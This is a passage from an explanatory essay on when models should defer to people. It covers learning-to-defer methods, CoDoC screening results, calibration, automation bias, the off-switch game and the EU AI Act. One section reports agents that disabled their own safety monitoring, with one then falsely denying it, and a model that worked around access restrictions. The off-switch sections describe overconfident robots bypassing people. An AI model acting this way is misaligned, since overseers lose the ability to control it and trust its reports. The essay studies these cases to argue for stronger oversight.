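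Madras and colleagues prove that ordinary abstention is the special case of deferral in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input. If the person is always right, the formula above becomes Chow's rule.

### Learning from a person's past decisions

Madras and colleagues named their approach learning to defer. Each training example contains an input, the right answer and the person's own decision. Training then tries to reduce the errors of the whole system:

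system's errors = model's errors on the cases it keeps + person's errors on the cases it hands over

"Predict Responsibly" simulated the person with a second network that had extra information, because real human decisions were hard to obtain. The tasks were to predict whether defendants would reoffend and to predict patients' health. One test reversed 30% of the simulated person's decisions about younger defendants or about men, making it less accurate overall than the model. The trained system deferred more often on the group where the simulated person was still reliable, and the best combinations of model and simulated person were more accurate than either alone.

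Gradient descent can't minimise a count of errors directly, because the count changes in jumps. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) solves this by treating "defer" as one more class. Its loss is the cross-entropy for the correct label, plus a second cross-entropy term for "defer" on the examples the person got right. The paper proves that the best possible network under this loss defers exactly when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's top answer.

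Suppose a photograph has a 60% chance of showing a cat, 30% a dog and 10% a fox, and the person has an 80% chance of labelling it correctly. The ideal outputs are these four numbers divided by their sum of 1.8, which gives 33% for cat, 17% for dog, 6% for fox and 44% for "defer". Since "defer" has the highest output, the photograph goes to the person.

Training the model and the deferral rule together can help because a small model can't learn everything and can skip the cases the person handles well. Mozannar and Sontag simulated this with linear models and an expert who was good at one of two groups. Joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only when the loss didn't reward the classifier for cases the expert got right. Otherwise the two approaches did equally well. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, the advantage was about 1 point, though it grew to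 about 8 points with only 2,000 training images. A model that has specialised in this way will also do badly on the skipped cases if the person is unavailable.

The need for human decisions is a practical obstacle. In a more realistic test, Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels per photograph, and drew one label at random to represent the person. They had human labels for only 5,000 photographs, so they trained a network to predict where people make mistakes and used its predictions for the rest. The combined system was right on 96.3% of new photographs, compared with 95.2% for the person alone, and the model classified about half of them. Training the two parts separately and comparing their confidences reached 95.1%, no better than the person alone.

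Combining a model with a person can also lead to less equal treatment of different groups. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets as offensive if they were in African-American English. The gap in false-positive rates was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.45 for a system that compared their confidences to decide when to defer.

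Estimates of a model's uncertainty can reduce the number of cases a person has to see. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added such estimates to a learning-to-defer system in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays, their system deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score of 0.96 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms).

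### Why the estimate of the person needs calibration too

A company that only wants its model to abstain can set a cutoff on any confidence scale. Deciding when to defer requires comparing the model's chance of being right with the person's, so both must be on the same scale. Suppose the model is right on 75% of some group of cases and the doctor on 70%. If the system estimates the doctor's accuracy at 85%, it will hand over the whole group, causing more errors than if the model had kept it, however well calibrated the model is.

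*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) identifies a flaw in how the extra-class method estimates the person's accuracy. The method divides the "defer" output by 1 minus that output. In the cat example, this gives 0.444 ÷ 0.556, or 80%. But softmax allows "defer" any output up to 100%, and an output of 60% would mean that the person is right 150% of the time.

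Such impossible values are common. Verma and Nalisnick simulated an expert who was right on 75% of the photographs in five CIFAR-10 classes and on 20% in the other five. The method estimated the expert's chance of being right at more than 100% for 39.4% of the test photographs. Even after they capped these values at 100%, the expected calibration error was 0.076.

The alternative method uses a separate yes-or-no output for each class and another for whether the person will be right, so each estimate stays between 0 and 100%. This lowered the error to 0.030, while the system's accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. Estimates outside this range don't always cause bad handovers, because the original method's decision depends only on which output is highest. They do harm when someone uses them to decide whether a handover is worthwhile, or to tell a hospital how often its doctors will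 be wrong.

A person's accuracy also depends on what they know. Suppose doctor A is right 80% of the time from the scan alone and 85% with the patient's history, while doctor B is right 75% of the time from the scan alone and 95% with the history. The case should go to B if the history is available and to A otherwise. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a system to choose the expert and the information together, with a penalty for using each.

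An inaccurate expert can be worth consulting if the errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who tracks changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. A system that learns to subtract the bias can use these forecasts, whereas one that has to accept them unchanged may stop asking for them. However, the system's first corrections will be poor, so a useful expert may look useless early on. This approach suits numerical predictions because their errors have a size and direction that the system can correct.

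### CoDoC in breast cancer and tuberculosis screening

Hospitals often can't retrain a commercial diagnostic model, for legal or technical reasons. Researchers at Google and DeepMind developed CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) to work alongside such a model without changing it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how CoDoC learns from past cases. For each case, it needs the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy, but not the images.

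For each score, CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinicians were each right on past cases with similar scores. The hospital chooses how much a missed disease counts compared with a false alarm. CoDoC then defers to the clinicians at scores where they did better under that weighting, typically a middle range. Because it uses measured accuracies, CoDoC doesn't need a score of 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of disease.

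The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom a method flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
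|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

CoDoC reduced the readers' work by two thirds without lowering accuracy. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, though the specificities imply a drop of about a fifth, from 39 to 31 per 1,000 women without cancer. CoDoC also did better than single readers on two sets of American mammograms. The diagnostic model had not trained on the population in one of these sets and was less accurate there, but CoDoC had first learned from several thousand local cases.

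The results for tuberculosis were mixed. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, pairing radiologists with each of five commercial models to decide who needed a laboratory test. CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of the models but did not help the two most accurate ones. To check whether a better rule could help those two, the researchers let CoDoC learn from the test cases and defer in up to ten ranges of scores. Even with this advantage, it gained almost nothing, because the radiologists had too little to add at any level of confidence. A rule that also used the image or the patient's history might still find cases where the radiologists do better.

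All of this evidence comes from historical data, and the team did no research in real clinical settings, as Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) state in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*. The readers recorded their opinions while working through ordinary screening cases. With CoDoC, they would see only a doubtful minority of cases and would know that the model had passed them on. They might concentrate harder, or tire sooner without easy cases in between. Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies to confirm the benefit.

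Radiologists and the model also had complementary strengths in a later system for grading liver scarring on CT scans. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number radiologists had to assess by 74–92% on the test sets. Test sets can't show how radiologists would perform once they no longer see the cases handled by the model.

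### Eight language models that could act or escalate

A language model usually has no separate rule for when to defer. If it can either act on its own judgement or ask a person, the choice depends on its training and instructions. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured this choice, which they call escalation, in eight models from four families. In the four main tasks, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer.

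Each model first made a prediction and then decided whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs, the prompt also included a measured accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Varying this figure let the researchers estimate the accuracy at which each model switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting.

The switching point was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 81% for Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so they would escalate more than half the time even if certain to be right. Size and model family did not predict these differences. The prompts in this part didn't specify how bad an error was compared with asking, so a low switching point isn't a mistake in itself. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as asking, and GPT-5-nano as if it were 11 times as bad. A company that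 replaced one with the other could get very different behaviour without changing its instructions.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. They removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, measured the escalation rate, and found which stated accuracy had led to the same rate. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% compared with an actual 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loans and up to 27 points too high on some comments. The method is indirect, since a model might also escalate less simply because the prompt doesn't mention accuracy.

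The researchers then tried to improve the models' choices between acting and escalating. They restored the accuracy figure and treated an error as four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act only if its accuracy is at least 75%. The table shows how often two models chose correctly.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
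| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly in 98–100% of cases, including on the film task, which they had left out of training.

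Without the accuracy figure, the fine-tuned model was still right about 84% of the time on hotels and loans, but a model could get a similar score without any self-knowledge. The fine-tuned model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The tests used six costs for an error, from 2 to 50 times the cost of escalating. A model that assumed 80% accuracy for every case would always act at 2 and 4 times the cost, and always escalate at 8 times or more. Acting at 2 times and escalating at 8 times or more are right for most cases, because few have an accuracy below 50% or above 87.5%. The assumed figure matters most at 4 times the cost, where acting is right only if accuracy is above 75%, and there the fine-tuned model was right only 48–68% of the time.

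So fine-tuning trained the model to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. A company that uses this method still has to measure the model's accuracy on each type of case and put the result in the prompt.

The experiment also counted the recorded human decision as the right answer, so escalating never led to an error. This is reasonable when the goal is to match someone's preferences. But a hotel manager may be no better than the model at predicting cancellations, and the experiment can't show whether the models would escalate the cases where a person does better.

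### When an agent should ask

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that each time an agent acts, it implicitly chooses not to ask. Asking before every step would leave the person with most of the work, so the agent has to choose when to ask.

A model should decide when to ask a person based on the chance that the whole task succeeds, rather than its confidence in single steps, because errors accumulate. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent and never corrected. An agent that asks only when its confidence in a step drops below 95% would never ask, yet it would complete only 67% of its tasks correctly. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so their success rate may fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

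Costs also vary between steps. One can rearrange the deferral formula to give the lowest confidence at which the agent should act alone:

threshold = person's chance of being right − cost of asking ÷ cost of an error

Suppose the person is right 99.9% of the time and asking them means a loss of 1 unit. An error in a draft that someone can easily correct might mean a loss of 2 units, so the model should ask if it is less than about 50% likely to be right. Wrongly deleting a customer's records permanently might mean a loss of 1,000 units, which raises the threshold to 99.8%. Showing with 95% confidence that the model is this reliable would take about 1,500 similar actions without an error.

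If the person approves requests in a hurry and is right only 90% of the time, the model's confidence threshold for deferring can't exceed 90%, however much damage an error would do. Keeping a backup may be safer in that case, because an error that can be undone does less damage.

The timing of a request is a problem of its own. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small model that can hand a task to a larger one partway through. At each step, a separate estimator uses signals such as token probabilities to update the chance that the small model will succeed. Compared with finishing the task alone, handing over is worthwhile if this chance is below

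helper's chance of being right − (cost of handing over − cost of the remaining steps) ÷ cost of an error

Suppose a human helper is right 95% of the time, and the penalty is 100 points for an error, 10 for handing over and 0.1 for each step the model takes. The model should then hand over if its chance of being right is below 95% with 100 steps left, 90% with 50 left or 85% at the end. The threshold is higher early on because handing over also avoids the penalty for the remaining steps.

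The formula leaves out a third option: continuing for a while and then deciding. Suppose the small model is almost finished and has an 80% chance of success. If an error counts as a loss of 100 units, finishing alone has an expected loss of 20. Handing over now has an expected loss of 15, with 10 for the handover itself and 5 for the 5% chance of an error afterward. Now suppose one more step will raise the model's chance of success to 95% with a probability of two thirds, or lower it to 50% with a probability of one third. The system can then finish in the good case, with an expected loss of 5, and hand over in the bad case, with an expected loss of 15. The average is about 8 units, so taking the extra step before deciding is best, although the expected chance of success is still 80%.

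This argument assumes that waiting to hand over does no harm. Shaikh penalizes computation, the handover and a wrong final answer, but not damage done before that answer. That suits a model that is writing an answer. But if an agent's next step is to send a payment, what it learns from that step comes too late to prevent a mistake. An agent should therefore ask a person before taking steps it can't undo.

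Shaikh also proves a limit on the extra cost from a poor estimate of success, which depends on how well calibrated the estimate is. He concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule for handing over, and that the main danger is the small model being confidently wrong. In a first test on programming problems, using models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, deciding whether to hand over partway through an answer gave better results for the same cost than deciding after the answer was complete. The estimates also separated successes from failures better as the answer progressed. The test used one fixed threshold, so it provides little evidence on whether changing the threshold over time would help. A person would also need longer than a model to understand a half-finished task, which makes late handovers more expensive.

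### When experts are busy

So far, the penalty for asking has been fixed, but in practice it rises when many cases are waiting. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) analyse a language model that answers a stream of questions and can send any of them to a queue for experts. Each waiting question adds a penalty in every round, and the best rule defers a question only if the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the full penalty for adding it to the queue.

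Suppose experts finish one question every two rounds on average. An error carries a loss of 10 units, an expert's answer a loss of 1, and each round of waiting a loss of 0.2. If the queue is empty, a new question waits two rounds on average, so deferring it carries a loss of 1.4 units and the model should answer only if its accuracy is at least 86%. If nine questions are already waiting, the average wait is 20 rounds, the loss from deferring is 5 units, and the threshold falls to 50%. If more questions are likely to arrive, the threshold should be lower still, because each question in the queue also delays the later ones.

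The system also has to estimate how accurate the model is, and it can do so only by consulting the experts. When it accepts the model's answer instead, it gets no feedback on whether that answer was right. A few lucky results could therefore raise its estimate so much that it stops consulting the experts, and it would then have no data to correct the estimate.

Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of accuracy. In a run of 50,000 questions, if experts have confirmed all five answers checked at a given confidence level, the method assumes that only 7% of answers at that level are correct. After 100 out of 100, it assumes 88%. The system therefore defers often at first and less as evidence accumulates, while still taking the queue into account.

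They tested the method on school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical questions, using agreement between repeated answers as the measure of confidence. Taking the queue into account made a large difference when deferred questions arrived faster than experts could answer them, and none when experts could answer each question before the next one arrived. The analysis assumes that experts are always right, whatever their workload. If a long queue makes them hurry, their accuracy falls, which is another reason to lower the threshold.

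When the queue is full, the system has to return the model's answer, however doubtful. A new scanner or an unfamiliar group of patients could fill the queue by making many cases doubtful at once, just when the model's answers are least reliable.

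## What human overseers can do with a model's confidence

In many systems, the model's own confidence determines which cases people review, and they can correct only the errors in those cases. If the model becomes confidently wrong, fewer of its errors reach them. This problem is harder to notice than a full review queue, because the queue gets shorter and the system seems to be working well.

### Errors that never reach a reviewer

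Suppose a hospital's network classifies 10,000 scans a month, and a doctor reviews every scan that the network classifies with less than 90% confidence. Then the hospital installs a new scanner whose sharper images raise the network's confidence but lower its accuracy.

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Scans reviewed | 1,000 | 600 |
| Network's errors among them | 200 (20%) | 90 (15%) |
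| Scans not reviewed | 9,000 | 9,400 |
| Network's errors among them | 90 (1%) | 376 (4%) |
| Share of all errors that reach a doctor | 69% | 19% |

The hospital's monthly report can cover only the reviewed scans, because nobody knows the right answers for the others. It shows that the network's error rate fell from 20% to 15% and that doctors had 40% less work. Meanwhile, the number of undetected errors has quadrupled. The network trained on American eye scans could have caused a similar problem in India, where it was typically more confident than in the United States.

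Retraining on the reviewed scans wouldn't help much, since few of the new errors are among them. The hospital could raise the threshold, but when confidence only partly separates right answers from wrong ones, people would have to review many correct answers to catch the errors. For language models answering factual questions, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds typical AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85. In its example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers. If a person handled everything discarded, that would be about 60 of every 100 answers.

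A safeguard that takes less work is to check a random sample of the scans that the network handles alone. In a sample of 200 a month, the hospital would expect 2 errors with the old scanner and 8 with the new one. An alarm set at 6 errors would go off in about four months out of five after the change, and fewer than one in fifty before it. The sample would catch only about 8 of the 376 errors, so it can reveal the problem but not fix it. The doctor should also read the sampled scans before seeing the network's answers, which can influence the reading.

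### What people think a language model knows

A reviewer who receives a case has to judge how far to trust the model's answer. Language models usually answer in text without giving a percentage for their confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's confidence comes across in that text. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They could not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers computed from its token probabilities.

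The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones when people read the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did little better than guessing, although the models had a fairly useful signal. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right.

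In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", in explanations of different lengths. People understood the wording and adjusted their estimates. But they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and the extra length didn't help them spot errors. Newer models may hedge more sensibly than these old ones, but they won't necessarily change readers' preference for long answers.

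Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

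A warning that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who can act on it. These participants had to answer every question from what they already knew. A doctor who can order another test might benefit much more from the same warning.

### How wrong advice changes expert judgment

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence, can lead even experts to give up a correct judgment when a machine disagrees. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Reviewing only low-confidence answers builds omission errors into the procedure, because nothing prompts anyone to check a confident answer that is wrong.

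*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study of commission errors by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
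|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time might soon lose its users' trust. The figures also compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they don't show how accurate the radiologists would have been unaided.

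In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, where the important threshold was 25%. In 560 estimates made with AI support, they crossed that threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of all the estimates, which is lower than the mammogram figures but not comparable with them, because the 560 estimates include cases where the AI's advice was right. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but the resulting estimates were farther from the truth.

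When a model's evidence is usually trustworthy, people can find it harder to reject the model's remaining errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a language model that answers dermatology questions with citations. Forty-six physicians first answered alone, then saw the model's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

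The citations were a good guide on average. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. In 48 decisions, a physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the level of support at random, the questions with seemingly supportive sources may also have been more confusing. Still, the physicians had good reason to rely on a signal that was usually right, even though it misled them in the cases where they most needed to reject the model's answer.

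Even when AI support helps doctors, the pair may do no better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three randomised trials. In the earliest, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In another, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they had no clear advantage over GPT-4 alone. In the most recent, from 2026, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its output before or after forming their own opinion, but the combination did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

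### Why showing calibrated confidence may not be enough

Overseers can be shown a calibrated percentage and left to decide how much weight to give it. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested this with rain forecasts and loan decisions. In the rain experiment, 150 people saw a predicted chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration had reduced the forecasting network's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, but calibration alone didn't bring people's decisions significantly closer to the forecasts.

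Correcting for how people perceive probabilities did work. According to prospect theory, psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of decision-making, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Under the formula that Nizri and colleagues used, people react to 90% as if it were about 79%, and to 10% as if it were about 17%. The program therefore shows roughly 90% when the real figure is 79%. This made people's decisions follow the predictions significantly more closely, although they didn't report trusting the system more.

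The experiment measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, not how good the decisions were. A number corrected to produce the intended reaction may also no longer be true, and a doctor who learns to read it literally will be overconfident. It seems safer to train regular users to interpret true percentages and to use such corrections only for the general public, if at all.

People can also trust a model too little. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI's past accuracy was about 76%. Seeing its answers raised their own accuracy substantially, to 49.8%, but they would have done much better by copying every answer. Explanations made them more confident but no more accurate (48.8%). The more confident people were before seeing the AI's answer, the less likely they were to accept one that contradicted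 theirs. The reported statistics imply that the experiment had only 27 participants.

A 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Nizri and colleagues, found that showing people a model's confidence helped them judge when to trust it but did not by itself improve the decisions they made with it. One reason was that a person needs information the model lacks to improve those decisions. Even then, it can be hard to combine that information with a calibrated confidence score.

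Suppose a network gives 200 scans a 70% chance of showing a tumour, and 140 of them do. The doctor finds half of these scans suspicious, but only 60% of those show tumours, compared with 80% of the rest. The network is perfectly calibrated, yet a doctor who reasonably raises the estimate for suspicious scans moves it in the wrong direction. Researchers call the doctor's and the network's confidence aligned if the outcome becomes more likely as both rise. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that the best way to combine the two can be learned more efficiently when alignment is perfect. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) found that alignment affected how useful AI help was to people guessing a card's colour in a game. A hospital could check for alignment by recording doctors' confidence before they see the network's.

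### Uncertainty about what people want

A model can have every fact right and still lack information about what its user wants. An assistant told to tidy a shared folder may have accurate data on which files are duplicates and when anyone last opened them, but none on whether the user would mind losing the old drafts. Asking the user would settle this in a way that more data about the files would not.

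*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about what a person wants can give a machine a reason to let her stop it. The robot in the game tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much a possible action is worth to her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

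Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.8 and −20 otherwise.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average.
- Waiting for a person who always chooses correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Waiting gains 4, which is the chance of harm times its size. The general rule, for a robot that would otherwise choose the better of acting and switching off, is

gain from waiting = the smaller of (chance of benefit × average benefit) and (chance of harm × average harm)

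The gain from waiting is never negative, so a robot that faces a perfectly rational person never has a reason to disable its off switch. The gain comes entirely from the information in her choice. If the robot were switched off at random, as in a power cut, waiting would never be better than the best of the other options.

Suppose another robot believes the same action is beneficial with probability 0.99. It expects to gain only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 from asking. If asking reduces the payoff by 1, this robot will act without asking, while the robot that assigns 0.8 will ask. If the true probability is 0.8, the overconfident robot gets 4 per action on average. It would have averaged 7 by asking, even after the reduction.

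The value of waiting for a person's decision also depends on how often she makes mistakes. Suppose she chooses wrongly 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, and asking carries no penalty. For a robot that assigns a 0.8 probability to the action being good, waiting still has an expected gain of 2.8. At 0.99, waiting has an expected loss of 0.81, which gives the robot a reason to bypass her. Bypassing a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot that overestimates its own knowledge will also bypass competent adults.

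### If the model of human preferences is wrong

The robot's incentive to defer depends on its beliefs about what people want, and engineers can get these wrong. If its model of human preferences leaves out some kind of harm, the robot gives that harm a probability of zero and expects to gain nothing from waiting. When someone then tries to stop it, the robot has to treat this as a human mistake. This objection is serious because the incentive disappears in the situation the off switch is for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct", and leave errors in the robot's model to future work.

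One reply is to make the robot more uncertain than the data suggest, but then it asks too often. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the need for a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful. In the example, a robot that believes 0.8 when the truth is 0.99 loses 1 by asking a question that gains it 0.2, a net loss of 0.8 per action. The opposite mistake loses 3. With these numbers, too much uncertainty is the better error, and the case for it gets stronger as the possible harm grows.

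*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. It concludes that developers should not build AI systems on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. That is good advice, but uncertainty is necessary rather than sufficient. A robot may be very unsure which of ten preferences a person has, even though her real preference is not among them.

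I think the only reply that meets the objection is to keep the switch out of the robot's reach. A wrong estimate may then lead to a bad action, but people can still stop the robot. The ability to stop an agent shouldn't depend on the agent allowing it, though the game is still useful for explaining when an agent should ask.

### Failures of confidence and failures of authority

In October 2026, two AI companies reported that their agents had exceeded what they were allowed to do. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers two cases where agents weakened safety monitoring during ordinary programming work. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases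 where its model Claude worked around access restrictions or submitted a form on a real website when it should not have. The company found minimal real-world impact.

Overseers can sort such failures by asking whether the action would have been acceptable if the agent had been right about all the facts. If a network misreads a scan, the answer is yes, because acting on a correct reading would have been fine. Better confidence estimates could prevent that error. But an agent that gets around an access restriction may be right that the data are there and would help with its task. Requiring 99% confidence in success wouldn't stop it, and no amount of evidence about the task would give it the authority it lacks.

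The two kinds of failure overlap when an agent is unsure what an instruction permits. Such an agent is uncertain about what people want, and asking could have resolved that uncertainty in both OpenAI cases. But it is unclear whether those agents were unsure, since OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" for their behaviour. If they confidently misread the instructions, a rule to ask when in doubt would have failed in the same way that review triggered by low confidence does.

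Developers therefore need limits that apply however confident the model is. An agent that lacks the credentials to change its own monitoring can't change it, however it interprets an instruction. Records that the agent can't edit let people check its account of what it did. Such limits will sometimes block legitimate work until a person approves the change, but that seems acceptable because they protect the means of oversight.

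### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, the people in charge must be able to

- understand what it can and can't do, and detect malfunctions;
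- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police, border and asylum uses are exempt.

These obligations do not apply yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them; it entered into force on 27 July, the law firm Cooley reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including hiring and credit, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI that serves as a safety component in products under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's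 *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

Article 14 doesn't mention confidence, probability or calibration. It doesn't require a system to flag doubtful answers, or require evidence that the system's confidence still matches its accuracy after conditions change. It also doesn't specify which cases a person must see, or require anyone to check a sample of the rest. Attentive doctors at the hospital with the new scanner could have a working stop button and still see no reason to press it.

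The requirement about automation bias is also weaker than it sounds, because being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. Requiring reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the model's answer would at least show how often they change their minds. According to Loyens & Loeff, the delay is meant to give time for technical standards and supporting infrastructure. Those standards could include rules on calibration and random checks without any change to the Act.
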